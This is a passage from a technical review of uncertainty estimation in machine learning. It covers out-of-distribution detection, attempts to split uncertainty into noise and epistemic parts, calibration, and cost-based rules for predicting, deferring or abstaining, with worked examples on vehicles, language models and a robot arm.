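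Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the best detector depends on the geometry of a network's features and on how severe the shift is. They used eight measurements of that geometry to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors for a new network, without using any out-of-distribution images for that network. The gap between the shortlist's best detector and the best available detector was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by using the strongest single detector in every case. But a developer without out-of-distribution images would not know which detector on the shortlist was best.

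A model can also predict well on unfamiliar inputs. Tangsali and colleagues trained a five-network ensemble on the airflow around fastback cars, then tested it on new fastbacks and two other body shapes. Its relative error in drag was 5.7% for the new fastbacks, 4.3% for notchbacks and 9.9% for estate cars. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have sent both notchbacks and estate cars to the slower simulation, although only the estate cars needed it for drag.

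For the same reason, detecting outside images is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty estimates, though Hofman and colleagues describe it as their most common use. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H by how well they detected outside images, and again by how well they identified the familiar images with the highest excess risk. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the outside images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different.

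### A benchmark on materials

Most detectors were developed for images. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 of them on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness. They divided the materials by composition or crystal structure, for example into oxides and everything else. They then trained the networks on the larger group and treated the smaller one as unfamiliar. Fifteen such divisions, five properties and four network designs gave 264 usable settings. The detectors used distance, density and related scores computed from the features. The study did not include ensembles.

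The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531. Yu and colleagues then trained classifiers on labelled examples of both groups to test whether the features distinguished them. For refractive index and shear stiffness, the average AUROC was 0.60, so the features contained some information that the detectors mostly missed. For the other three properties, it was 0.50. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict those properties from coarse information such as density. Still, it would be surprising if the features contained no usable information about something as basic as whether a crystal contains oxygen, so this result needs replication.

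The network's error was larger on the unfamiliar group in only 153 of the 264 settings. In those 153, the best detector's AUROC rose by about 0.18 each time the ratio of unfamiliar-group error to familiar-group error doubled, although the ratio explained less than half of the variation. Detectors therefore did better where the shift raised the error more, but not well enough to rely on. When Yu and colleagues withheld the predictions with the highest scores, they achieved at most 37% of the improvement over random withholding that was possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

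### Operating conditions, monitoring and new data

No detector recognises every unfamiliar input, so developers need to define the conditions a system is meant for, such as road types, speeds, weather, lighting and camera models, and test it in each. A car can check many of these conditions directly with a map, a clock or a rain sensor. These checks work even if the network computes the same features for new conditions as for old ones. They cannot cover conditions that nobody thought to list, so monitoring the inputs is still useful.

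Tangsali and colleagues advise testing any uncertainty score on deliberately shifted cases before using it as a safeguard. One of their measures divides the growth factor of the predicted uncertainty by that of the error. If a shift doubles the error but raises the predicted standard deviation by 20%, the result is 1.2/2 = 0.6, and the stated uncertainty is too small for the new conditions even if it was right for the old ones.

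Pooling inputs makes small shifts easier to detect. If a feature's average moves by half a standard deviation, a score based on one image has an AUROC of only 0.64. The average over 100 independent images moves by five standard errors. The alarm comes too late for the first images, but it can stop the rest of a fleet from continuing under the new conditions. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can be detected only by a similar check on residuals, which is slow when outcomes take long to arrive.

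Haußmann and colleagues list new data, recalibration and domain knowledge as ways to deal with a shift once a developer has found it. Li and colleagues add that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. They also say that developers should decide whether they want a system to flag a new condition or handle it. Handling the condition is often better when images are noisy or come from a new hospital's scanner.

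If only the inputs have changed, the developer can add labelled cases from the new conditions to the old training set. But the old cases can mislead the model if the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. A model trained on equal numbers of stops with new and worn brakes would predict that a car at 50 km/h stops in 17.5 metres, which is too long for new brakes and too short for worn ones. Adding brake wear as an input would make both sets of stops useful again.

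## Can the parts be told apart in practice?

A developer whose software reports separate estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty needs to know whether each estimate measures what its name suggests. This is hard to check because the true values depend on the true distribution of outcomes for each input, and an ordinary data set has only one outcome per input. Simulations provide that distribution, and data with many human labels per case provide a rough substitute. Without either, researchers use proxy tasks, checking whether the epistemic estimate detects unfamiliar inputs, whether the noise estimate is high where human labellers disagree, and whether the two estimates rank cases differently.

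### What a good separation should do

Suppose a developer predicts a car's braking distance at one speed by averaging 100 recorded stops, whose distances have a noise variance of 4 square metres. The training-sample variation of that average is 4/100 = 0.04. With 25 stops it would be 0.16, while the noise variance would still be 4. Removing data should therefore raise the epistemic estimate and leave the noise estimate unchanged.

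Adding noise raises both parts. If the noise variance rises to 16 and the developer again has 100 stops, the training-sample variation rises to 0.16, because the average of noisier stops is less precise. A test that required the epistemic estimate to stay constant when noise is added would penalise a correct method.

Corrupted inputs are even harder to interpret. Blurring an image hides information, which adds noise. If the network has never trained on blurred images, its epistemic uncertainty should rise as well. Many tests assume that corruption raises only epistemic uncertainty, so they penalise noise estimates for a rise that may be correct.

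### Correlated estimates on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh ran the first broad comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They reimplemented 19 methods and tested all of them on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. Twelve of them produce a second-order distribution (a distribution over class probabilities), so the entropy split applies to them. These include deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace approximations and evidential networks, the last of which output the distribution directly.

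For each of the twelve, they ranked the test images by average entropy, the usual noise estimate, and again by mutual information, the usual epistemic estimate. On ImageNet, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Where the correlation is highest, a car would hand over almost the same images whichever of the two estimates it used. Splits derived from other losses gave similar results.

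Some correlation is expected because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks have less data where the noise is high. To estimate this unavoidable part, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the models' epistemic estimates with the entropy of human labels and got at most 0.45. They attribute the rest to the formulas. But errors in the labels and in the estimates both tend to lower a correlation, so the unavoidable part may be larger.

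No method was clearly best on the proxy tasks either. A Mahalanobis distance was best at telling corrupted images from clean ones, but it was the only method that Mucsányi and colleagues had trained for this task, using the same corruptions at the same severity. Its lead disappeared at the next severity level. For noise, the correlation with the entropy of human labels was between 0.37 and 0.46 for every method except the Mahalanobis distance, which had practically no correlation. Pairing it with an ordinary network's uncertainty gives two scores with a correlation of only 0.15, which Mucsányi and colleagues consider a promising start. But low correlation is easy to achieve, since even random scores would be uncorrelated with the network's uncertainty.

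### How closely the true parts are related

Paplhám and colleagues object to judging a separation by correlation at all. If a model makes its avoidable errors mostly on ambiguous inputs, the true parts are strongly correlated, and good estimates should be too. They propose another test for data with repeated labels. Treating the votes as the truth, they compute the noise $A$ and the excess risk $E$ at every image. They prove that the best rule for declining cases, under limits on both risk and excess risk, ranks them by

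$$(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le 1.$$

The test measures how far the best combinations of a method's two estimates fall short of these ideal rankings. A score of 0 means the combinations match the ideal rankings, and 1 corresponds to a random order. Correlated estimates can score well if the true parts are also correlated.

Wizgall and colleagues measured the true correlation between the noise and the posterior variance in 312 partly synthetic regression tasks, where they knew both. The tasks varied in noise, data coverage and the kind of function to be learned. The correlation averaged 0.42. For a deep ensemble, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.36, slightly below the true value. One method based on boosted decision trees had a correlation of 1.00, so its two estimates ranked every case identically.

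When the epistemic target was posterior excess risk, which includes bias, the correlation between the deep ensemble's estimates was too strong by 0.10. The problem still looks milder than it did on ImageNet. However, Wizgall and colleagues tested regression, and classification with entropy has its own limits.

Their results also show that the right amount of correlation does not guarantee good estimates. Across the 17 methods, correlations with the true noise ranged from 0.42 to 0.86, but correlations with the posterior excess risk were lower, from 0.16 to 0.69. The methods whose two estimates were least entangled were not generally the most accurate.

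Wizgall and colleagues also tested a proxy task directly by training each method on the chemical measurements of white wines and using its epistemic estimate to detect red ones. Most red wines lie far from the training data, and the ranking of methods by detection closely matched their ranking by accuracy. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the two rankings agreed about as much as they would by chance. In the detection ranking, the deep ensemble rose from sixth to first, while a Gaussian-process method, one of the two most accurate, fell from second to ninth. A developer who chose a method by this task could pick a poor estimator or a good one, depending on which red wines were in the test.

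### Limits built into the entropy split

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) found that some combinations of average entropy and mutual information cannot occur, whatever the networks output.

Average entropy and mutual information add up to total entropy, which is at most 1 bit when there are two classes. If every network outputs about 0.5, the average entropy is already close to 1 bit, so the mutual information must be close to 0. The two parts therefore cannot both be high, even for an image that is both foggy and unlike anything in the training data.

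The other limit applies when uncertainty is low, and it depends on the number of networks. Suppose an ensemble's average probability for "pedestrian" is 0.05, so the total entropy is 0.29 bits. For a fixed average, disagreement is greatest when as many networks as possible are completely certain:

| Networks | Outputs with the most disagreement | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Epistemic share |
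|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.25 and four zeros | 0.16 | 0.12 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.5 and nine zeros | 0.10 | 0.19 | 65% |
| 20 | 1 and nineteen zeros | 0 | 0.29 | 100% |

With two or five networks, the split must count most of this uncertainty as noise, even if all of it comes from limited data. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more. The impossible combinations all have an average entropy of at most $1/N$ bits for $N$ networks, or 0.2 bits for five.

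This limit affects many test images because networks are confident about most of them. It probably explains only part of the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged their ensembles, the limit weakened as predicted, but the entanglement showed no clear trend. They measured entanglement by whether average entropy detected unfamiliar classes better than mutual information did.

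### Larger networks disagree less

Mutual information can also shrink as networks grow. According to Christensen and colleagues, Fellaji and Pennerath described an "epistemic uncertainty hole" in 2024. Mutual information was small in their large networks even when training data were scarce, which is when it should be large. Christensen and colleagues observed a similar pattern in four networks with 4 to 41 million parameters. Both parts fell as size increased, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20%.

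In 2025 Kirsch suggested a mechanism that Christensen and colleagues summarise as implicit ensembling, in which a large network may act like an average of many smaller ones. Kirsch's experiments with wider networks, and with ensembles whose members were themselves ensembles, were consistent with this. In the earlier distance example, squared bias was 4, training-sample variation 4 and procedural variation 1. If each network is replaced by an average of ten, procedural variation falls to 0.1. Disagreement within an ensemble of these averages is a tenth of what it was, but reducible error falls only from 9 to 8.1.

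Disagreement does drop in this example, because training runs differ less, but it would be a mistake to read this as a tenfold drop in epistemic uncertainty. Small disagreement values can still rank cases well. In the experiments of Christensen and colleagues, detection of unfamiliar classes improved with network size. But a car that handed over to the driver whenever disagreement exceeded a fixed threshold would do so far less often after an upgrade to a larger network, so the developer would have to set the threshold again.

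### Ambiguous questions

Most tests of language models use questions with one correct answer. On these, if a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the split evidently reflects a lack of knowledge about which is right, so the entropy of the output works as an epistemic estimate. Tomov and colleagues examined questions with several valid answers. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) reports that the performance of existing estimators fell to near random on those questions.

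Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) describe the theory behind the result in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*. The same output can be the best available one in different situations. For a fair coin toss, an output of 0.5 for each side is exactly right, with a KL divergence of 0 from the truth. If the question has a single answer that the model never learned, the same output is 1 bit from the truth. No formula that uses only this output can distinguish the two situations. An ensemble provides more information, but its members may all output 0.5 in both.

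Mukherjee and colleagues saw the effect in MAQA\*, a question set for which Tomov and colleagues had estimated the distribution of answers from large collections of text. A deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time on the least ambiguous questions, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, on the most ambiguous. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because even a model that predicts the exact distribution will often miss the recorded answer to an ambiguous question, and no estimate can predict errors that are due to chance. A fairer test would compare each estimate with the model's actual distance from the true distribution.

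The same problem occurs when models divide images into regions. Christensen and colleagues cite work by Kahl and colleagues on this task, in which epistemic measures also responded to disagreement between annotators. Methods that separated the parts in simulated data did not consistently do so in real data.

### Is the distinction itself at fault?

These results have led to a dispute over whether the measures or the two categories themselves are wrong. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) blamed the measures in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They listed properties that a measure of uncertainty should have, including the shift property discussed earlier, and showed that the entropy-based measures lack several of them.

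One such property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance. If every probability of a pedestrian from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, Alamri and colleagues calculate a mutual information of 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. If only 0 and 1 are plausible, it is 1 bit, although this is arguably a state of greater knowledge. The objection has limited force because mutual information measures how much learning the true probability would help to predict the next outcome. Learning that the probability is 0 or 1 determines the outcome, while learning that it is 0.4 leaves much of the uncertainty. Mutual information therefore ranks the two cases correctly for a developer who wants better predictions, but not for one who wants to know how little the data have narrowed down the probability.

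Another property is that uncertainty should increase when the predictions spread further apart around the same average. Total entropy depends only on the average prediction, so in this example it is 1 bit in both cases. Mutual information always rises, because the spread lowers the average entropy of the predictions while the total stays the same. Grünefeld and colleagues mistakenly list mutual information as lacking this property.

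Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions of the two categories contradict one another and that a spectrum of uncertainties would be more useful. For example, an ensemble of the earlier pedestrian models that cannot use outlines has zero epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement among its members or whatever more data would remove, but a large amount if it means everything other than noise. Each definition still gives a clear answer once a developer has chosen it, so the contradiction is a reason to state the definition rather than give up the distinction.

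Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and replace the pair. They point out that researchers have used "aleatoric" for at least four quantities, among them the entropy of the training outcomes, the average entropy across models, and the entropy that the model's prediction would have after unlimited data. Two words cannot cover them all. Their alternative starts from a loss. Uncertainty $h$ is the lowest expected loss that the model can achieve by its own probabilities, which gives variance for squared loss and entropy for log loss. The reducible part is the expected fall in $h$ after $m$ more cases, collected according to a stated plan $\pi$:

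$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m)=h[p_n]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big].$$

In the earlier example, six of ten night images show people, and every probability was equally likely beforehand. The model's probability that the next night image shows a person is 7/12, and its uncertainty under squared loss is 0.243. Calculated from the model's own probabilities, ten more night images would lower this uncertainty by 0.008 on average, and an unlimited number would lower it by 0.019. Daytime images would not lower it, because this model does not use them. How much of the uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data the developer plans to collect.

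The estimate can be far off. If 90% of such images really show a person, unlimited data would lower the uncertainty to 0.09. That reduction of 0.153 is eight times the estimate. If half do, the uncertainty would rise slightly, to 0.25. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information had the same weakness. When data were scarce, it was often a poor estimate of how far a model's entropy would eventually fall. In their simulations, it better estimated how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters, which may explain why it can still be useful for choosing which examples to label.

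Their proposal makes the assumptions explicit, but it covers only one remedy, more data. The formula counts approximation error, such as that of the straight line fitted to braking distances, as irreducible. Alamri and colleagues show that the expected reduction under unlimited data corresponds to only the limited-data step of their own decomposition. This reduction excludes the effects of a richer model class or longer training.

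Sale and colleagues defended the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in 2026. Alamri and colleagues report that Sale's group considers the distinction's supposed failures to be "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". In the group's view, what counts as reducible depends on what the developer can change (the data, the inputs or the class of models), so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one project and epistemic in another.

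This is close to what Bickford Smith and colleagues propose, and much of the remaining disagreement is about vocabulary. Sale and colleagues are right that the categories are meaningful once the setting is fixed, since noise has an exact definition for given inputs. But blaming particular formulas understates how hard estimation is. In the example of the coin and the unlearned answer, no formula that uses only the model's predictions can tell the two apart. The developer needs other information, such as repeated labels or a record of the model's errors.

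### Variance in place of entropy

One practical response is to measure spread by variance. For a class to which model $\theta$ gives the probability $p_\theta$, with average $\bar p$, the split is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta).$$

Two networks that output 0.9 and 0.1 have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 is disagreement. Grünefeld and colleagues write that this split avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues identified. It passes the shift test, but it ranks the following two cases in the same order as mutual information does. If every probability is equally plausible, the epistemic variance is 0.083, and if only 0 and 1 are plausible, and equally so, it is 0.25. The total still depends only on the average probability. Since the total cannot exceed 0.25, high noise keeps the disagreement term small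 here too.

An ensemble of large language models takes a lot of compute, so Grünefeld and colleagues estimate both parts from a single network. Their epistemic estimate is the squared length of the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the weights, which measures how much small changes to the weights would alter the prediction. The estimate assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. On small synthetic problems, its rank correlation with a reference estimate from posterior sampling ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

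Their noise estimate is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the network's own output. The derivation assumes that $p$ equals the average prediction $\bar p$, but then $p(1-p)$ is the total variance, which includes disagreement. For the networks that output 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate would be 0.25, although the noise term is 0.09. On questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), the two estimates combined ranked wrong answers above right ones 63% of the time, the best average among the methods compared. On trivia questions, they did little better than chance.

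### Calibrating both parts together

Even when an ensemble's two estimates rank cases sensibly, their sizes may be wrong. The usual correction, temperature scaling, adjusts the averaged prediction with one number and so makes every case more certain or every case less certain. *JUCAL* uses two numbers. The constant $c_1$ makes each network more or less confident, and $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the differences between networks. If $f_m$ is network $m$'s output on the log scale, before conversion to probabilities, and $\bar f$ is the average, the adjusted output is

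$$\frac{\bar f+c_2\,(f_m-\bar f)}{c_1}.$$

The method then converts these outputs to probabilities and averages them. It chooses the pair of constants that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases.

Suppose two networks give log-odds of 1 and 3 for "pedestrian", for an average probability of 0.84. Setting $c_2$ to 2 moves the log-odds to 0 and 4, and the average probability drops to 0.74. If both networks had given 2, the same setting would have changed nothing. The correction can therefore reduce confidence where networks disagree without affecting it where they agree.

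In tests on six text-classification tasks with ensembles of fine-tuned language models, the method reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. On most data sets, an ensemble of five models with this correction did better than an ensemble of fifty with temperature scaling, and took about a tenth of the compute to run.

They also compared models trained on 10% of the data with models trained on all of it. For ensembles of fifty, the epistemic estimate fell substantially on all six tasks as the data increased, while the noise estimate showed no systematic decline. A good separation should behave this way, but the result is only indirect evidence about the parts, because the log loss used to set the constants scores only the combined prediction. Rescaling the networks' disagreement also cannot reveal an error that they all share.

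### Training separate outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues use a separate output for each part. A frozen language model converts the text into features. One output learns to predict the entropy of human votes from these features, and the other learns to predict the size of the model's error. Each output has its own weights, which the other's training target does not affect.

On five text data sets, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for deep ensembles. Part of this difference comes from a penalty on correlation during training. Without it, the correlation on a set of restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23. Accuracy did not suffer. But if the true parts are correlated, as they were in the regression tasks of Wizgall and colleagues, pushing the correlation towards zero makes the estimates less accurate.

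The noise output improved most. On the restaurant reviews, its correlation with the entropy of the votes was 0.74, compared with 0.41 for a deep ensemble, though the ensemble had not been trained on that entropy. The correlation of the epistemic output with actual errors rose only from 0.28 to 0.35. The epistemic output's training target is also partly noise, because a model that correctly outputs a probability of 0.6 still has an error of 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the label. Lahlou and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise for this reason.

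Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the two estimates could be used to choose what action to take on each question. They divided 500 MAQA\* questions into four groups by whether each estimate was high or low. For comparison, they used semantic entropy, which measures how much a language model's answers vary in meaning. The table gives the share of correct answers in each group, with the number of questions in brackets.

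| Epistemic | Noise | Proposed action | Semantic entropy | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Trust the answer | 78% (198) | 76% (119) |
| High | Low | Collect more data | 61% (52) | 66% (136) |
| Low | High | Send to a person | 79% (53) | 83% (127) |
| High | High | Decline to answer | 55% (197) | 60% (118) |

The separate outputs filled the four groups almost evenly, which Mukherjee and colleagues treat as evidence that the split is useful. But each estimate divides the questions roughly in half, so any two uncorrelated scores, even random ones, would produce groups of similar size. The groups' accuracies are more informative, and they show little advantage for separate outputs. The accuracy gap between the groups marked for more data and for human review is 17 percentage points with separate outputs and 18 with semantic entropy.

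The group sent to a person also has the highest accuracy, so reviewers would spend their time on the questions the model answers best. Their review could still be worthwhile if they noticed the ambiguity and asked what the user meant. The experiment did not measure whether human review improved those answers, or whether more training data improved the answers in the group marked for it.

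## Choosing an action by the source of uncertainty

Suppose a slow delivery vehicle that has time to wait comes upon the shape by the road. Driving on does 100 units of harm if the prediction is wrong, and stopping does 20. If the prediction has a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected harm from driving on is 30, so the vehicle should stop. In general, a system should abstain when the expected harm from an error exceeds the harm from abstaining. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, trace the option to abstain back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. The rule uses only total uncertainty, because a 30% chance of error leads to the same expected harm whether it comes from fog or from too few night images.

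### Plain abstention

A score that measures only epistemic uncertainty is wrong for this decision, because on a foggy image the networks in an ensemble can agree completely on a prediction that will be wrong half the time. In the ranking rule of Paplhám and colleagues, a developer who cares only about the number of errors sets λ to ½, which gives noise and excess risk equal weight.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five networks to recognise facial expressions. They compared declining difficult faces based on the highest class probability of a single network with declining them based on the mutual information of all five. The single network, which took a fifth of the computation, had an error rate of 0.073 among accepted faces, averaged over all possible acceptance rates, compared with 0.086 for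 mutual information.

The same holds for pixels. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) used a network to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina and passed uncertain pixels to a person. Mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout gave a misclassified pixel a higher uncertainty score than a correctly classified one 72% of the time. The variance among predictions for six flipped or rotated copies of the photograph, a simpler score that doesn't separate noise from epistemic uncertainty, did so 88% of the time. Most errors were at vessel edges and thin tips, where the prediction tends to change when the image is rotated.

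The deferral rule mattered as much as the score. With a fixed threshold on the dropout score, the system deferred 33% of pixels and the error rate among the rest fell by 27%. When Maganti multiplied the same score by how close the prediction was to 0.5, the system deferred 11% of pixels and the error rate among the rest fell by 49%. However, the test set contained only 20 photographs.

Maganti also found that temperature scaling did not improve deferral, because it doesn't change the order of the scores, and only the order matters when a fixed share of cases goes to a person. Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities because it compares a probability with a penalty. If a vehicle's estimated chance of error is 10% but the true chance is 30%, it may drive on when it should stop.

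### When the source changes the decision

The source of uncertainty matters when the vehicle can take actions that reduce different parts of it. Suppose a second sensor reading carries a penalty of 5 and removes the noise part, while a review by a remote expert carries a penalty of 12 and removes the epistemic part. The expert can recognise more kinds of objects than the model can, but sees the same foggy image. The chance of error is 0.30 in both columns below. In the noisy case, 0.25 of it is noise and 0.05 is epistemic. In the unfamiliar case, 0.05 is noise and 0.25 is epistemic.

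| Action | Expected cost, noisy case | Expected cost, unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the prediction | 30 | 30 |
| Stop | 20 | 20 |
| Second sensor reading | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 25 = 30 |
| Expert review | 12 + 25 = 37 | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| Sensor reading and expert review | 17 | 17 |

The best action is a sensor reading in the noisy case and an expert review in the unfamiliar one. If the vehicle mistakes the unfamiliar case for the noisy one, it takes a sensor reading and incurs a loss of 30 instead of 17. The opposite mistake is worse, because the vehicle requests an expert review and incurs a loss of 37 instead of 10.

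A developer can't choose between the two remedies from a total of 0.30 alone. A developer who doesn't trust the separated estimates can always use both remedies, at a cost of 17. If the two cases are equally common, perfect separation lowers the average cost to 13.5, and each mistake adds 20 on average. The separated estimates are therefore worth using only if they are wrong in fewer than 17.5% of cases. Many systems may not be that accurate, because the estimates often track each other closely ("Can the parts be told apart in practice?"). The example also overstates how well the remedies work, since a real sensor reading removes only some of the noise and a real expert makes mistakes.

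Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, apply similar reasoning to language models that carry out long tasks with tools. Such an agent can continue, ask the user, make a new plan, defer or stop. Lin and colleagues argue that the important quantity is how much intervening now would change the outcome, which can differ greatly between two runs that are equally likely to fail. In the table, the sensor reading saves 20 in the noisy case and nothing in the unfamiliar one. An agent's stated confidence may be a poor guide to when to intervene. In runs of up to 50 steps, it did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

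### Predict, route or abstain

Peale and colleagues worked out the best choice for a system with a cheap model and an expensive "oracle", such as a much larger model or a human expert. Let $A$ be the noise part of the expected loss and $E$ the excess risk of the cheap model. Consulting the oracle costs $\alpha$ and abstaining costs $\beta$. If the oracle knows the true distribution, the expected costs are

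$$\text{predict: } A+E,\qquad \text{route to the oracle: } A+\alpha,\qquad \text{abstain: } \beta.$$

The same noise term appears in the loss from predicting and the loss from routing to the oracle, so it cannot affect the choice between them. Routing has the lower loss exactly when $E$ exceeds $\alpha$. The system then compares the lower of the two losses with $\beta$.

Suppose the vehicle has no second sensor, so the expert's fee $\alpha$ is 12 and the cost of stopping $\beta$ is 20. In the noisy case, $E$ is 5, which is less than the fee, so the vehicle should not consult the expert. Predicting costs 30, so it should stop. In the unfamiliar case, $E$ is 25, and consulting the expert lowers the total cost to 17, which is less than the cost of stopping. If the noise in that case contributed 10 instead of 5, the total with the expert would be 22 and the vehicle should stop.

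A human can do worse than the model on a noisy case. Peale and colleagues suggest treating one expert's opinion as a random draw from the true distribution. If six in ten images like this one contain a person, an expert who says "person" six times in ten, independently of what is there, will be wrong 48% of the time. A model that always says "person" will be wrong 40% of the time, and the majority view of many experts will have an error rate close to that. A human can help with noise only by getting new information, for example by walking over to look or by asking a user what an ambiguous request meant.

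To estimate $A$ and $E$, Peale and colleagues use cases that each have several independent labels. They group the cases by the model's predicted class and confidence, then compare the labels within each group. Suppose the model gives "person" a probability of 0.6 for every image in a group. If the labels on each image split six to four between "person" and "signpost", the expected squared loss of 0.24 is all noise. If 60% of the images have only "person" labels and the rest have only "signpost" labels, the loss is still 0.24, but all of it is reducible. The method needs a fair number of labels per case. With two labels per image, a plain calculation would count half of the noise as reducible, because two people often agree by chance. Peale and colleagues recommend a corrected estimator for small numbers of labels, though they used the plain one in their experiments.

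If the estimated distributions are accurate, the resulting router does nearly as well as the best router that bases its decision on the model's prediction. This holds for any bounded proper loss and any costs, so a developer can change the fee for the oracle without retraining.

On synthetic data, the split was clearly better than total uncertainty for choosing which cases to send to the oracle. On three real data sets with many human labels (two of sentence pairs, plus CIFAR-10H), it made little difference. Most of the split's large initial advantage on these sets disappeared once the researchers calibrated the cheap model. Total and irreducible loss were highly correlated across the groups, so both scores selected much the same cases.

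A regression model trained to predict the reducible loss directly matched or beat the split on some data sets. It became less effective when the researchers changed the loss, while the split adapted without retraining. In another test, on sentence pairs, a router that could predict, route or abstain had lower costs than routers limited to two of these actions. This shows that having a third action helps, but not that a single score with two thresholds would have chosen worse among the three.

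### Two thresholds

Many designs simplify the cost calculation by setting one threshold for each estimate:

| Epistemic estimate | Noise estimate | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Accept the prediction |
| Low | High | Ask for more information, or give a hedged answer |
| High | Low | Defer to a person or a stronger model |
| High | High | Reject the case: give no answer, or move to a safe state |

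Inoshita and Ueno's system checks the epistemic estimate first. If it is above its threshold, the system sends the face to human review, whatever the noise estimate. Otherwise the system checks the noise estimate, and a high value leads to an answer such as "surprise or fear". This order keeps the system from presenting an unfamiliar image as an ambiguous but familiar face, though only when the networks disagree about the image. It also makes statistical sense, because the networks learned to estimate noise from their training data and so have little basis for estimating it on an image unlike any in that data. In Peale and colleagues' rule, by contrast, the order is only a convenient way to find the action with the lowest loss.

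Inoshita and Ueno tested their design on photographs of faces with ten human votes each. Half of the test images were clean, and half were artificially damaged, for example with blur or random noise. They aimed to reject the damaged images while keeping clean faces on which the voters disagreed. At a threshold that rejected 70% of the damaged images, the epistemic estimate kept 18.0% of these ambiguous faces, compared with 9.8% for a single network's confidence.

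The split beat a single score here, but neither did well. Rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The epistemic estimate was often higher for an ambiguous clean face than for a damaged image, which defeats the purpose of the design. Its correlation with the voters' disagreement was 0.59, close to the noise estimate's 0.66.

More than half of the improvement came from using five networks instead of one. On a summary measure where 0.5 is chance, the single network scored 0.396, the ensemble's total entropy scored 0.453 and its mutual information scored 0.492. Inoshita and Ueno are right that a threshold on total uncertainty can't distinguish ambiguous faces from unfamiliar ones if both have high totals. But their results show that the epistemic estimate has to be much better before a second threshold is useful.

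### Different remedies for a robot arm

The strongest results for separate signals come from a simulated robot arm. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an arm with a trained, fixed controller on lifting a cube. They added noise to the arm's sensors, doubled the cube's mass, or did both.

The system detected and responded to each disturbance separately. Its "aleatoric" signal was the Mahalanobis distance between the current sensor readings and those from normal operation. When this distance was high, the system averaged five fresh readings. Its "epistemic" signal came from five networks that predicted how the readings would change after each movement, and was the error of their average prediction. When this error was high, the system made the arm's movements 30% smaller. Kumar and colleagues trained the networks on noisy as well as clean readings, so that sensor noise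 alone would not raise the error much.

The comparison system used the same two signals but applied both remedies whenever either was high. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 attempts that succeeded.

| Controller | Normal | Noisy sensors | Double mass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always average readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always reduce movements | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
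| Either signal triggers both remedies | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Each signal triggers its own remedy | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

With the heavier cube, the combined trigger did worse than leaving the controller alone, as it did in all four changes of mass or friction that Kumar and colleagues tried. Smaller movements help with a heavy cube but not with a noisy sensor, where they only weaken the arm's response. When the researchers increased the cut in movement size from 15% to 50%, success under both disturbances fell from 63.2% to 54.8% with the combined trigger but stayed between 79% and 81% with separate triggers.

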